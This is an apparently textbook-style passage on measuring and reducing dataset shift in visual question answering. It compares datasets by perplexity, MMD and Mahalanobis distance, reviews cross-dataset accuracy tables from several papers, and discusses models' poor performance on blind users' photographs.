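Removing a cue works only if the tester already suspects one. Comparing the text of two datasets directly does not require a suspect, and researchers did this before anyone ran the identification test on VQA. Ferraro, Mostafazadeh and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research*, measured how well the text of one collection of captions or questions predicts the text of another. They trained a simple language model on one collection, which estimated the probability of each word from the four words before it, and applied the model to 20,000 sentences from another. If the model gives the *N* words of the test text the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, then

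perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

A perplexity of 20 means that predicting the next word is, on average, as hard as choosing among 20 equally likely words.

Questions from an early release of VQA v1 had a perplexity of 19.6 under a model trained on other questions from the same dataset, and 366.8 under a model trained on COCO's captions. Some of that gap is expected, because captions are statements. But the perplexity was still 317.7 under a model trained on COCO-QA, which also consists of questions about COCO photographs. For comparison, COCO's captions had a perplexity of 36.2 under their own model and 75.3 under one trained on captions from Flickr30K, a different collection of photographs.

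Perplexity can mislead when a training collection is small. A model trained on a few thousand captions from the UIUC Pascal dataset had a perplexity of 47.8 on the Brown corpus, a general collection of English text, while a model trained on the Brown corpus itself had a perplexity of 237.1. The Pascal model's score is misleadingly low, since photo captions cannot be better training for general English than the Brown corpus itself. The likely cause is its vocabulary of only about 1,000 words. If a model treats every unfamiliar word as the same "unknown word", text full of unfamiliar words becomes easy to predict.

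Ferraro and colleagues also measured sentence complexity with the Yngve and Frazier scores, which count the nodes in a sentence's grammatical tree in different ways. COCO-QA's questions averaged only 8.65 words, but their Frazier score was 9.69, compared with 9.11 for COCO's captions and 6.50 for VQA. COCO-QA's text was also harder to predict for a language model trained on 30 billion words of general English, with a perplexity of 199 against 113 for VQA. Ferraro and colleagues suspect that the program that turned captions into questions produced unnaturally complex sentences.

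### Separating meaning from syntax

Perplexity depends on both what a question is about and how it is worded. Zhang, Maidment and colleagues (2021), in *Domain-robust VQA with diverse datasets and methods but no target labels*, measured the two separately for nine datasets: the eight described earlier and the clip-art part of VQA v1, which they counted as its own dataset. They converted 10,000 random questions from each dataset into two lists of numbers per question. The first list contains 768 numbers from the language model BERT and mainly represents meaning. The second contains 20 simple features of syntax, such as the question's length and its number of conjunctions, pronouns and prepositions. The separation is not perfect, because BERT's numbers also reflect some syntax.

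They then calculated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between each pair of datasets. MMD compares how similar questions are across two datasets with how similar they are within each one:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are questions from one dataset, and y and y′ are questions from the other, each represented as a list of numbers. The function k(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²) measures similarity. It is 1 if the two lists are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by γ. Suppose the average similarity is 0.8 within each dataset. If it is also 0.8 between the datasets, the result is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.8 = 0. If it is only 0.5 between them, the result is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.6. Zhang and colleagues call this result the MMD. Strictly, it is the square of the MMD, but squaring doesn't change the order of the distances.

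The table gives the distance of each dataset from VQA v2. The last column replaces the question features with the output of ResNet-101, an image recognition network, on 10,000 images per dataset.

| Dataset | Question meaning | Question syntax | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v1 (photographs) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| VQA v1 (clip art) | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| Visual Genome | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
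| Visual7W | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| VizWiz | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| GQA | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| COCO-QA | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| CLEVR | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.54 |

The distances are comparable only within a column, because their scale depends on the features. GQA is as close to VQA v2 in meaning as Visual7W is, but about twice as far from it in syntax. This makes sense, because GQA asks about similar everyday photographs but a program built its questions from patterns. CLEVR, which uses templated questions about scenes of cubes and spheres, is far from VQA v2 on both measures. Visual7W and Visual Genome are only 0.01 apart in meaning and 0.04 in syntax, as expected, since Visual7W is a cleaned subset of Visual Genome.

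The zeros for VQA v1 and v2 show a limit of the method. VQA v2 was meant to change the answers to VQA v1's questions, and measuring the distance between questions cannot detect that change. Zhang and colleagues list seven distributions in which VQA datasets can differ, including the distribution of answers given the question, but they measured only the images and the questions.

Photographs alone gave Chao and colleagues only 52.3% accuracy in identifying the dataset, and the image distances support the explanation that this is because both of their datasets draw on COCO. The images of Visual7W and VQA v1 are 0.02 apart, while those of VizWiz and VQA v1 are 0.21 apart. VQA v1's clip-art scenes show the reverse of the 2018 result, with questions nearly the same as VQA v2's but very different images.

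### Scoring individual examples

MMD gives one number for a pair of datasets, which does not show which examples are responsible. Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025), in *FRAMES-VQA*, instead scored each example by its distance from the VQA v2 training data. They used the Mahalanobis distance:

S(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

z is the list of numbers for the example, μ is the average of these lists over the training data, and Σ measures how much the training data vary in each direction. If each example had only one number, S would be how many standard deviations that number is from the average.

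Huang and colleagues trained PaliGemma-3B, a vision-language model, on VQA v2 and tested it on VQA v2 and nine other datasets. Accuracy was lower on datasets with a larger average distance from the training data, with a correlation of −0.74 for images, −0.63 for questions and −0.78 for the two together. Among the examples that were farthest away overall, 46% had only an unusual question, 10% had only an unusual image, and 15% had both. Many of the unusual questions, such as "What type of feed does this breed of horse need?", required outside knowledge or reading text in the image.

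These results seem to conflict, because questions account for most of the unusual examples but image distance tracks accuracy more closely. The choice of datasets may explain this, since most of the nine are variants of VQA v2 that use its photographs, so few of their images are likely to be unusual. The share of unusual examples therefore depends on which datasets the researchers included, and does not show which kind of change reduces accuracy more. The correlations are also based on only ten datasets.

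Huang and colleagues checked their distances with MMD and reported similar trends, but the MMD figures offer little support for those distances. With 1,000 examples per dataset and γ = 1, the MMD for questions, multiplied by 10,000, was 20.02 for VQA v2 itself and 23.18 for VizWiz. If the averages include each example paired with itself, the formula gives 20 when no example resembles any other, because the two averages within datasets are 1/1,000 each and the average across datasets is 0, which makes 0.002 before multiplying. Nearly all of each score would then be an effect of sample size. Anyone using MMD needs to choose γ to suit the typical distance between examples, and should check the score for two samples from the same dataset.

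### Changing one side at a time

Distances between datasets show where they differ, but not which differences lower a model's accuracy. *Question Generation for Evaluating Cross-Dataset Shifts in Multi-modal Grounding* (Akula, 2022) lists several possible reasons why a model trained on VQA v2 might fail on VizWiz: worse photographs, more conversational questions, and fewer examples to learn from. Separating these causes requires changing one while keeping the others fixed.

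Zhang and colleagues did this with CLEVR. They paraphrased its questions with a language model trained on pairs of duplicate questions from the website Quora. Separately, they redrew its images in other artistic styles, keeping the original colours because many of the questions ask about colour. The correct answers stayed the same. They then tested five models that had learned from the original CLEVR:

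- RelNet processes the image and the question separately and then combines them.
- LXMERT is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with prior training on large collections of images and text.
- NSCL is neuro-symbolic, which means that it first identifies the objects in the image and then works through the question as a series of logical steps.
- MAC and TbD are hybrids of the neuro-symbolic and older approaches.

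| Model | Original CLEVR | Paraphrased questions | Images in style 1 | Images in style 2 | Paraphrased questions and style 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSCL | 98.0% | not tested | 71.0% | 60.6% | not tested |
| MAC | 93.4% | 52.2% | 45.9% | 60.9% | 28.1% |
| TbD | 99.1% | 52.9% | 55.7% | 70.4% | 36.1% |
| RelNet | 93.7% | 49.6% | 20.5% | 46.2% | 19.1% |
| LXMERT | 94.8% | 53.4% | 50.6% | 58.0% | 36.6% |

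Paraphrasing lowered the four models' scores by similar amounts, between 41 and 46 points. Zhang and colleagues describe LXMERT as the most robust to changes in questions and credit its prior training on language, but it was only half a point ahead of TbD. The models differed much more on new image styles. In the first style, RelNet fell to 20.5% while NSCL scored 71.0%. This supports Zhang and colleagues' argument that a model is more robust to visual changes if it recognises objects and reasons about them in separate steps.

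That argument has some gaps. NSCL was not tested on paraphrases because the part that translates questions into logical steps was not public, and that part may well be sensitive to wording. TbD's result is also uncertain, because another table in the paper, apparently for the second style, gives it 36.3% instead of 70.4%, though the other four models have similar scores in both tables.

The restyled images still contained the information needed to answer the questions. Models trained on them from the start scored between 88.6% and 95.9%. Zhang and colleagues give no equivalent figures for the paraphrased questions, so some of the drop in scores on those may come from paraphrases that changed the meaning.

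Results on CLEVR probably overstate the effect of a new image style. MAC's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 45.9% on CLEVR, but in the same kind of test on photographs it fell only from 54.0% to 41.0% on VQA v2 and from 44.6% to 37.3% on GQA. CLEVR's images all come from the same rendering program, so a model trained on them has not been exposed to other styles. Models can also answer many questions about photographs without the image, which would limit the drop in accuracy.

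Zhang and colleagues also conclude from transfer between real datasets that differences in meaning do more harm than differences in syntax. In their example, models trained on GQA did better on VQA v2 than models trained on Visual Genome, although GQA's syntax is farther from VQA v2's. But the two training sets are almost equally far from VQA v2 in meaning, at 0.06 and 0.07. A simpler explanation is that "yes" and "no" are the most common answers in both VQA v2 and GQA, while Visual Genome has hardly any yes/no questions.

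In *CrossVQA*, Akula, Changpinyo and colleagues (2021) changed the questions and the photographs separately. They trained a model to write questions and answers about an image in the style of either VQA v2 or VizWiz. They used it to write VizWiz-style questions about VQA v2's photographs, and VQA v2-style questions about photographs from VizWiz and from Open Images, a large collection without questions. Crowd workers removed irrelevant questions and corrected wrong answers. The table shows the accuracy of three models trained on VQA v2.

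| Photographs | Question style | LXMERT | VisualBERT | ViLBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | VQA v2 | 60.1% | 58.1% | 62.5% |
| VQA v2 | VizWiz | 50.5% | 55.1% | 57.8% |
| VizWiz | VQA v2 | 25.0% | 21.4% | 26.6% |
| Open Images | VQA v2 | 38.6% | 43.6% | 44.8% |

Changing the style of the questions lowered scores by 3 to 10 points, and changing to VizWiz photographs lowered them by 35 to 37. Some of the larger drop may come from photographs too blurred or badly framed for anyone to answer questions about. The model-written questions were also less relevant, as workers judged 69.8% of the VQA v2-style questions about VizWiz photographs relevant, compared with 97.8% for VQA v2 photographs. Poor photographs are probably not the whole explanation, because changing to Open Images photographs still lowered scores by 15 to 22 points.

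VizWiz-style questions reduce performance only slightly, even though their wording differs substantially from that of the original VQA v2 questions. Akula and colleagues compared the word frequencies of the question sets using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical frequencies and rises as they diverge. It was 0.57 between the original VQA v2 and VizWiz questions, and only 0.09 between the original VizWiz questions and the VizWiz-style ones written for VQA v2 photographs. But many VizWiz questions begin with phrases such as "Can you please" or "Please tell me", which make the dataset easy to identify and which a model can ignore without losing anything it needs to answer.

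Paraphrasing hurt performance much more on CLEVR than on VQA v2, probably because CLEVR's template questions have a narrow range of wording, while the crowd workers who wrote the VQA v2 questions asked for the same thing in many ways.

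## Measuring how much accuracy is lost on another dataset

To test directly whether a VQA model's skill carries over, researchers train the model on one dataset and test it on another. They usually present the results in a table with a row for each training dataset and a column for each test dataset. Chao and colleagues did this for Visual7W and VQA−, the version of VQA v1 without yes/no questions.

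| Trained on | Tested on Visual7W | Tested on VQA− |
|---|---|---|
| Visual7W | 65.7% | 28.1% |
| VQA− | 53.4% | 55.6% |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right gives the within-dataset accuracies. Two numbers in the same column come from the same test questions, so the difference between them is the loss from direct transfer. On Visual7W, the model trained on VQA− scored 12.3 points lower than the model trained on Visual7W. On VQA−, the model trained on Visual7W scored 27.5 points lower than the model trained on VQA−.

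Comparing accuracies along a row can mislead because the datasets have different numbers of options. Visual7W has four per question and VQA− has 18, so a random guess is right 25% of the time on Visual7W and only 5.6% of the time on VQA−. The model trained on VQA− scored 55.6% on its own dataset and 53.4% on Visual7W, but this small drop understates the loss. The adjustment for chance used earlier for identification scores puts the numbers on a common scale, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On this scale, the Visual7W model scores 0.54 and the VQA− model 0.53 on their own datasets, so they learned them about equally well. On each other's datasets, the VQA− model scores 0.38 and the Visual7W model only 0.24.

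The decoys probably explain much of this imbalance. For each option, the model uses the image and question to estimate how likely that option is to be correct, then picks the option with the highest score. It therefore learns what both right and wrong answers look like in its source dataset. Many of the decoys in VQA v1 are popular answers such as "2" and "white", and a model trained on Visual7W has had little practice rejecting them.

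More elaborate models did no better. Chao and colleagues repeated the test with two models that use attention, which gives more weight to the relevant parts of the image and, in one of the models, to the relevant words of the question. These models lost 9.6 and 12.4 points when moved from VQA− to Visual7W, and 31.0 and 27.6 points when moved from Visual7W to VQA−.

### New decoys and five datasets

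To compare more datasets, Chao and colleagues used the same automatic procedure to generate six new decoys for every question. This made chance accuracy 14.3% on every dataset and let them include Visual Genome and COCO-QA, which have no decoys of their own. They also removed the yes/no questions from VQA v2 and called the result VQA2−.

| Trained on | Visual7W | VQA− | Visual Genome | COCO-QA | VQA2− |
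|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual7W | 52.0% | 45.6% | 49.1% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| VQA− | 46.1% | 53.7% | 44.8% | 59.0% | 50.7% |
| Visual Genome | 58.1% | 52.6% | 58.5% | 65.5% | 50.1% |
| COCO-QA | 30.1% | 35.1% | 29.1% | 75.8% | 33.3% |
| VQA2− | 48.8% | 55.2% | 47.3% | 60.3% | 53.8% |

With the new decoys, a model trained on VQA− lost 5.9 points on Visual7W instead of 12.3, and a model trained on Visual7W lost 8.1 points on VQA− instead of 27.5. Much of the original loss therefore came from how the two datasets' decoys were made. The remaining loss comes from the questions, the correct answers and whatever differences the new decoys preserve.

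A model trained on Visual Genome scored 58.1% on Visual7W, 6.1 points higher than a model trained on Visual7W itself. Chao and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the two datasets and Visual Genome's larger number of training examples. For the same reason, the model trained on VQA2− scored higher on VQA− than the model trained on VQA− itself, 55.2% to 53.7%.

The measured loss therefore depends on the amount of training data as well as on the difference between the datasets. Chao and colleagues also trained models on a sixteenth of the target dataset, using the original decoys. Within-dataset accuracy on Visual7W then fell from 65.7% to 53.9%, almost the same as the 53.4% from direct transfer. The loss shrank from 12.3 points to half a point, although the transferred model had not changed. A fair test of the difference between two datasets would train on equal numbers of examples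 from each. Testers also need to check for shared examples. Visual7W is a subset of Visual Genome, so a careless split could put Visual7W's test questions, or other questions about the same photographs, into Visual Genome's training data.

COCO-QA has the highest within-dataset accuracy, but models trained on it transfer by far the worst, losing between 18.6 and 29.4 points on the other datasets. Models trained on the other datasets all scored higher on COCO-QA than on their own test questions. COCO-QA's questions seem to be easy but narrow, which is plausible because a program generated them from captions. High accuracy on such a dataset is a poor predictor of accuracy on others.

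### Answers that the source dataset lacks

Open-ended models that choose from a fixed list of frequent training answers cannot correctly answer any question whose answer is not on the list. Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by giving all their models the same list, the 1,000 most common answers across five datasets. They tested the hybrid model MAC and the transformer LXMERT on transfer between VQA v2 and each of the other four datasets.

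| Model | Other dataset | Within VQA v2 | Within the other dataset | VQA v2 to the other | The other to VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | CLEVR | 53.3% | 95.9% | 29.8% | 18.7% |
| MAC | GQA | 53.3% | 44.4% | 32.0% | 35.6% |
| MAC | VQA v1 (clip art) | 53.3% | 48.3% | 33.6% | 31.7% |
| MAC | Visual Genome | 53.3% | 33.3% | 26.2% | 23.1% |
| LXMERT | CLEVR | 67.6% | 84.9% | 31.6% | 34.8% |
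| LXMERT | GQA | 67.6% | 58.2% | 50.5% | 51.5% |
| LXMERT | VQA v1 (clip art) | 67.6% | 56.3% | 34.3% | 34.6% |
| LXMERT | Visual Genome | 67.6% | 41.0% | 36.7% | 31.4% |

Zhang and colleagues divided each transfer score by the within-dataset accuracy on the target, because some datasets are harder than others. LXMERT trained on VQA v2 reached 87% of the within-dataset accuracy on GQA (50.5 out of 58.2) but only 37% on CLEVR. LXMERT kept a larger share of the within-dataset accuracy than MAC in every case except the transfers to and from clip art.

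They also conclude that GQA and Visual Genome are more useful sources for VQA v2 than CLEVR. That holds for MAC, but LXMERT scored 34.8% on VQA v2 after training on CLEVR and only 31.4% after training on Visual Genome. One likely reason is that LXMERT's prior training included questions from GQA and VQA v2, so its score after training on CLEVR partly reflects what it had already learned from VQA v2. Visual Genome's shortage of yes/no questions also matters, because a model trained on it gets almost no practice at answering "yes", even though that answer is on the shared list.

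Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022), in *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, measured how much of the accuracy loss comes from missing answers. They took two models already trained on large collections of images and captions, ViLBERT and ALBEF, and fine-tuned them (continued their training) on the questions in each of four VQA datasets. One version of each model chose its answer from a list, and another wrote its answer piece by piece. The table shows the accuracy of the ALBEF version that writes its answers.

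| Fine-tuned on | VQA v2 | GQA | Visual Genome | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | 72.1% | 50.1% | 39.2% | 19.8% |
| GQA | 50.3% | 64.2% | 22.8% | 12.5% |
| Visual Genome | 33.4% | 23.6% | 44.6% | 12.3% |
| VizWiz | 34.4% | 22.8% | 9.1% | 47.1% |

Every model lost accuracy on every other dataset. VQA v2 was the best training set for each of the other three, although Visual Genome is larger. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that VQA v2 has the most varied questions.

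For the versions that choose from a list, they calculated the highest score each list allows. A model with Visual Genome's list could score at most 52.7% on VQA v2, even if it correctly answered every question whose answer was on the list. A model with VQA v2's list could score at most 43.6% on VizWiz. The models scored at least 21.5 points below the limit in every case, so answers missing from the lists cannot explain all of their errors.

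A version that generates its answers isn't limited to a fixed list, but it seldom produces answers that were rare or absent in its training data. Agrawal and colleagues therefore also compared models on only the questions whose answers were frequent in both datasets. The next table gives ALBEF's loss of accuracy in percentage points, first on all questions and then on this subset.

| Fine-tuned on | VQA v2 | GQA | Visual Genome | VizWiz |
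|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | – | 14.1, then 14.1 | 5.4, then 5.4 | 27.3, then 23.9 |
| GQA | 21.8, then 15.1 | – | 21.8, then 14.3 | 34.6, then 30.4 |
| Visual Genome | 38.7, then 9.6 | 40.6, then 18.4 | – | 34.9, then 28.4 |
| VizWiz | 37.7, then 35.0 | 41.4, then 39.4 | 35.4, then 45.1 | – |

Agrawal and colleagues correctly emphasise that a loss remains in every case, but it shrinks a great deal for some pairs of datasets. Three quarters of the loss from training on Visual Genome and testing on VQA v2 disappears. Most of that loss came from a lack of training on answers such as "yes" and "no", rather than from a failure to understand VQA v2's questions.

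Many VizWiz questions cannot be answered from the photograph, and the models trained on VizWiz learned to label questions unanswerable too often. They answered "unanswerable" or "unsuitable" to 35% of the questions in VQA v2, 39% in GQA and 65% in Visual Genome, although all of those questions should have answers.

ALBEF's pretraining may also have inflated its transfer scores. It included captions for photographs from COCO and Visual Genome, which supply the images for VQA v2, GQA and Visual Genome's own questions. VizWiz was the only test dataset whose photographs came from an entirely different source.

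### From "identifiable" to "will not transfer"

The losses that Chao and colleagues measured agree with the prediction they had made from their identification scores. As explained earlier, though, a high identification score makes a large loss possible without making it certain. A theorem about learning shows what else the loss depends on. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a limit on the error rate of a model on a target dataset:

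error on target ≤ error on source + D + λ

Two models of the same kind, such as two copies of a neural network with different weights, may give different answers to some share of a dataset's questions. D is the largest gap, for any such pair, between that share on the source and on the target. λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any one model of this kind can achieve. If a model's error on the source is 30%, D is 10 points and λ is 5 points, its error on the target is at most 45%.

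The proof takes three steps. Let *h* be the trained model and *b* the model that achieves the lowest total error, λ.

1. Whenever *h* is wrong about a target question, either *b* is wrong too or the two models disagree. So the target error of *h* is at most the target error of *b* plus their rate of disagreement on the target.
2. By the definition of D, their rate of disagreement on the target is at most their rate of disagreement on the source plus D.
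3. On a source question, the two models can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. So their rate of disagreement on the source is at most the sum of their source errors.

Adding these gives the source error of *h*, plus D, plus λ, which is the sum of the two errors of *b*. Ben-David and colleagues state the result for tasks with two possible labels, but the three steps also work for questions with many possible answers.

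This is only an upper limit on the error, and when the datasets are very different, it is so high that it excludes nothing. A simpler version replaces D and λ with the total variation distance between whole examples. Chao and colleagues' classifier told VQA− and Visual7W apart 96.9% of the time, which implies a distance of at least 0.94. The model trained on VQA− had an error of 44.4% on its own dataset, so the limit on its error on Visual7W is at least 138%. Its actual error was 46.6%.

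Suppose that two datasets ask the same things about the same photographs but phrase the questions differently. One always asks "What is the man sitting on?" and the other "What kind of furniture is the man using?" A classifier could identify the dataset every time, but a model that had learned the right rule (find the man, look at what is under him and name it) would score the same on both. λ would be zero, because one model can answer every question correctly. D could still be large, because other models might agree with each other on the first phrasing and disagree on the second.

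Another model might have learned to answer "chair" whenever a question contains the words "sitting on". If most of the men in the photographs are on chairs, it could also score well on the first dataset, but it would have no rule for the second. The identification score does not depend on which model is trained, so only a test on the second dataset would show how the models differ.

Real models seem to lie between these two cases. Agrawal and colleagues found that most VQA v2 questions with the answer "chair" have the form "What is ... sitting on?", while those in GQA mostly ask what kind of furniture something is. ViLBERT trained on VQA v2 got 48% of the "chair" questions right in VQA v2 and 38% in GQA. They also trained it on GQA, where questions about pets tend to include the word "animal". Its accuracy on questions with the answer "dog" was then 47 points lower in Visual Genome, which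 has questions like "Who is holding the Frisbee?", than in GQA. These comparisons do not completely isolate the effect of phrasing, because the photographs also differ between datasets.

The datasets can also differ in which answer counts as correct. *Lecture 2*, a set of slides on transfer learning (Tian, 2024), presents a related limit with separate terms for differences in the inputs and in the rule that connects inputs to answers. VQA datasets differ in both ways. For example, when a model trained on VQA v2 was asked "When was this photo taken?" about a picture in Visual Genome, it correctly answered "winter", but the only accepted answer was "daytime". Even a model with perfect understanding would lose marks here if it had learned the answer style of another dataset.

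To find out how much accuracy models lose in this way, Agrawal and colleagues had people mark the answers from both versions of ViLBERT. They used 10,000 questions from each dataset, except for VizWiz, where they used 1,440 answerable ones. Five people judged each answer, which counted as correct if at least four accepted it. Human marking raised scores by up to 33.5 points, and on most datasets it raised them more for transferred models than for models trained on the same dataset, but the transferred models still did worse. The human marks are uncertain, because the five judges split three to two on 32% of the questions.

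### A recent model on ten datasets

The experiments with MAC, LXMERT and ALBEF date from 2021 and 2022. Huang and colleagues, whose distance measurements appeared earlier, fine-tuned a newer model, PaliGemma-3B, on VQA v2 and tested it on nine other datasets. Six of these are related to VQA v2 and three are distant from it. The "before" column gives the model's score without fine-tuning.

| Dataset | What differs from VQA v2 | Before | After |
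|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 validation | Nothing | 54.4% | 86.3% |
| IV-VQA | Images without an irrelevant object | 64.0% | 94.4% |
| CV-VQA | Images without a relevant object | 44.7% | 69.4% |
| VQA-Rephrasings | Wording of the questions | 50.1% | 78.9% |
| VQA-CP | Which answers are common | 54.3% | 86.2% |
| VQA-CE | Questions where shortcuts fail | 30.7% | 71.7% |
| AdVQA | Questions that people wrote to fool a model | 30.5% | 49.8% |
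| *Average of the six related sets* | | *45.7%* | *75.1%* |
| TextVQA | Reading text in images | 14.9% | 42.1% |
| VizWiz | Blind people's photographs and questions | 16.8% | 22.9% |
| OK-VQA | Questions that need outside knowledge | 28.6% | 48.3% |
| *Average of the three distant sets* | | *20.1%* | *37.8%* |

Accuracy fell from 86.3% on VQA v2 to 75.1% on the related sets and 37.8% on the distant ones, but fine-tuning raised every score. These results are consistent with the model having learned something general from VQA v2 along with habits specific to that dataset.

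The drop to 37.8% comes from comparing scores along a row, so it combines the loss from transfer with the difficulty of the new questions. The "before" column helps to separate them. The distant sets were already much harder for the model, at 20.1% against 54.4%. IV-VQA's questions were easier for the model from the start, which is why its score is higher than VQA v2's. A full measurement of the loss would also need models trained on TextVQA, VizWiz and OK-VQA.

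VQA-Rephrasings is the closest of these to a test of phrasing alone, because it asks the original questions in new words. The fine-tuned model scored 7.4 points lower on it than on VQA v2. The drop was about 8 or 9% of the score both before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning does not seem to have made the model more sensitive to phrasing, but it did not remove the sensitivity either. Some of the new wordings may also have changed the meaning of the question.

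The VQA-CP result is not a real test of transfer, because some of the test questions come from the VQA v2 training set, on which Huang and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) built VQA-CP by merging the training and validation questions of VQA v2 and re-dividing them so that the common answers to each type of question differ between the new training and test sets. The new test set has 219,928 questions, but VQA v2 has only 214,354 validation questions, so at least 5,574 test questions must come from the original training set. The true number is probably far higher, at roughly 148,000, because about two thirds of the merged questions were training questions and Agrawal and colleagues divided them without regard to which set they came from.

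Even without this overlap, the test would not work, because the model has to be trained on VQA-CP's own training set, where the common answers differ from those in the test set. One leading model of the time scored 59.7% on VQA v2 but only 36.3% on VQA-CP when trained this way. PaliGemma was trained on the normal VQA v2 training set instead, and its scores on the two datasets were within half a point of each other for every fine-tuning method. Without VQA-CP, the average for the related sets is 72.8%.

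Huang and colleagues also wanted to know whether some ways of fine-tuning preserve more of a model's general ability than others. They compared six, all of which used LoRA, a technique that trains a small number of added weights:

- Ordinary fine-tuning lets the weights change freely.
- Linear probing trains only the final layer.
- LP-FT trains the final layer first and then the rest.
- WiSE-FT averages the weights of the original model and the fine-tuned one.
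- FTP sets a limit on how far each layer can move from its original weights, and learns the limits during training.
- SPD holds back only the layers whose changes are not consistently reducing the training error.

| Method | VQA v2 | Six related sets | Three distant sets | All nine sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 54.4% | 45.7% | 20.1% | 37.2% |
| Ordinary | 86.3% | 75.1% | 37.8% | 62.6% |
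| Linear probing | 78.2% | 67.4% | 30.2% | 55.0% |
| LP-FT | 86.0% | 73.4% | 31.2% | 59.3% |
| WiSE-FT | 71.4% | 63.3% | 33.9% | 53.5% |
| FTP | 81.8% | 72.3% | 42.0% | 62.2% |
| SPD | 87.4% | 75.9% | 38.9% | 63.6% |

SPD scored highest on VQA v2 and on the related sets, but only slightly above ordinary fine-tuning. FTP scored highest on the distant sets, 4.2 points above ordinary fine-tuning, but was 4.5 points below it on VQA v2. Someone choosing a method by its VQA v2 score would therefore not have chosen FTP.

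Two further experiments limit the conclusion that fine-tuning helps everywhere. Before fine-tuning, another model, LLaVA-7B, scored 3.3% on VQA v2 and 0.7% on the distant sets. These scores are too low to reflect what the model could see, probably because its answers were not in the short form that exact matching requires. If so, some of the gain from fine-tuning comes from learning the expected format.

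Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned PaliGemma on a tenth of GQA's training data. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its score on VQA v2 from 54.4% to 65.0%, still 21.3 points below the model trained on VQA v2. ALBEF lost 21.8 points on the same pair of datasets in 2022, though it was trained on all of GQA. Linear probing on GQA lowered PaliGemma's score from 45.7% to 39.6% on the datasets related to VQA v2 and from 20.1% to 14.4% on the distant ones. Fine-tuning on a narrower dataset can therefore remove some of a model's general ability.

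### Questions from blind people

Fine-tuning on VQA v2 raised PaliGemma's VizWiz score by 6 points, the smallest gain in the table. This result matters most because VizWiz is the only one of the ten datasets whose questions come from people who needed the answers.

Gurari and colleagues found the same problem when they released VizWiz. Three of the best models of the time, trained on VQA v2, scored between 13.4% and 14.5% on VizWiz, while people scored 75%. Gurari and colleagues attribute the poor transfer largely to missing answers, since only 824 of the 3,000 most common answers in VizWiz were among the 3,000 most common in VQA v2. Fine-tuning on VizWiz raised the scores to about 47%, and training on VizWiz from scratch did almost as well. Transfer was also poor in the other direction, with scores between 21.8% and 31.8% on VQA v2.

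The average hides where the improvement came from. The table shows the results for the model that scored highest after fine-tuning.

| Type of answer | Share of VizWiz questions | Trained on VQA v2 | Then fine-tuned on VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 4.8% | 58.2% | 66.9% |
| Number | 1.7% | 7.1% | 22.0% |
| Unanswerable | 34.6% | 6.0% | 77.6% |
| Other | 58.9% | 14.3% | 29.4% |
| All | 100% | 13.4% | 47.5% |

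Nearly three quarters of the overall improvement came from recognising unanswerable questions, based on multiplying the gain on each question type by that type's share of the questions. This is useful because a blind person who hears that a photograph is no good can take another one. But the model still got fewer than a third of the "other" questions right, which include those asking what something is or what a label says.

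Current vision-language models learn from far more varied data, but most of the photographs they train on still come from sighted people. Morgan, Gergle and colleagues (2025) tested four of these models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.2 90B and Molmo 72B, on photographs of household products taken by blind and low-vision people. The study used 729 clear photographs from VizWiz and 1,130 with at least one fault, such as blur, rotation or poor framing. Sighted people could recognise every product in a set of examples that included cereal, soup and a cortisone cream, but none of the models identified them all fully and accurately. Newer models may do better, but comparing clear and faulty photographs is a good way to test them, because it changes only the image quality and keeps the same kind of question.

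An ordinary accuracy score treats all wrong answers alike, but for a blind user a confident wrong answer can be worse than none. In *VisAssist*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on videos recorded by visually impaired people. The models could not tell whether information was missing from the scene or the recording was too poor to show it, and they made up answers that could be hazardous. In *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*, Hildebrandt (2026) reports similar research in which models often gave no sign that they were unsure, and illustrates the danger with a person holding two nearly identical boxes of medicine.

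Questions in standard VQA datasets usually fit the picture, because the people who wrote them could see it. A blind person may ask about something that is not there. In *VIABench* (2026), a benchmark of videos from blind people, a user standing on an ordinary staircase asked a question that did not match the scene, and several open-weight models described a broken escalator. Proprietary models identified the staircase correctly and were generally much better at such questions. The open-weight models also tended to give directions that only a sighted person could follow.

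## Adapting a model to a dataset it was not trained on

A model that loses accuracy on a new dataset can be trained on labelled examples from that dataset, but there may be too few of them or they may be too expensive to collect. Domain adaptation methods adjust the model, or its inputs, using few or no labelled examples from the target dataset. Chao and colleagues proposed such a method for multiple-choice VQA in the same 2018 paper as their identification test, and it uses the same kind of classifier.

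### Disguising the target's questions and answers

The method leaves the source-trained VQA model unchanged and adjusts the text features it receives. One small network adjusts the averaged word vectors of each target question, and another adjusts those of each answer option, so that both resemble those from the source dataset. Most earlier methods adjusted the features of both datasets and then retrained the model, and had to repeat this for every new target.

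Each network has one hidden layer of 128 units and adds its output to the original vector, so it only has to learn a correction. Chao and colleagues train the two networks to minimise

mismatch + λ × answer loss

where λ is a weight that sets the balance between the two terms. (It has nothing to do with the λ in Ben-David and colleagues' theorem.)

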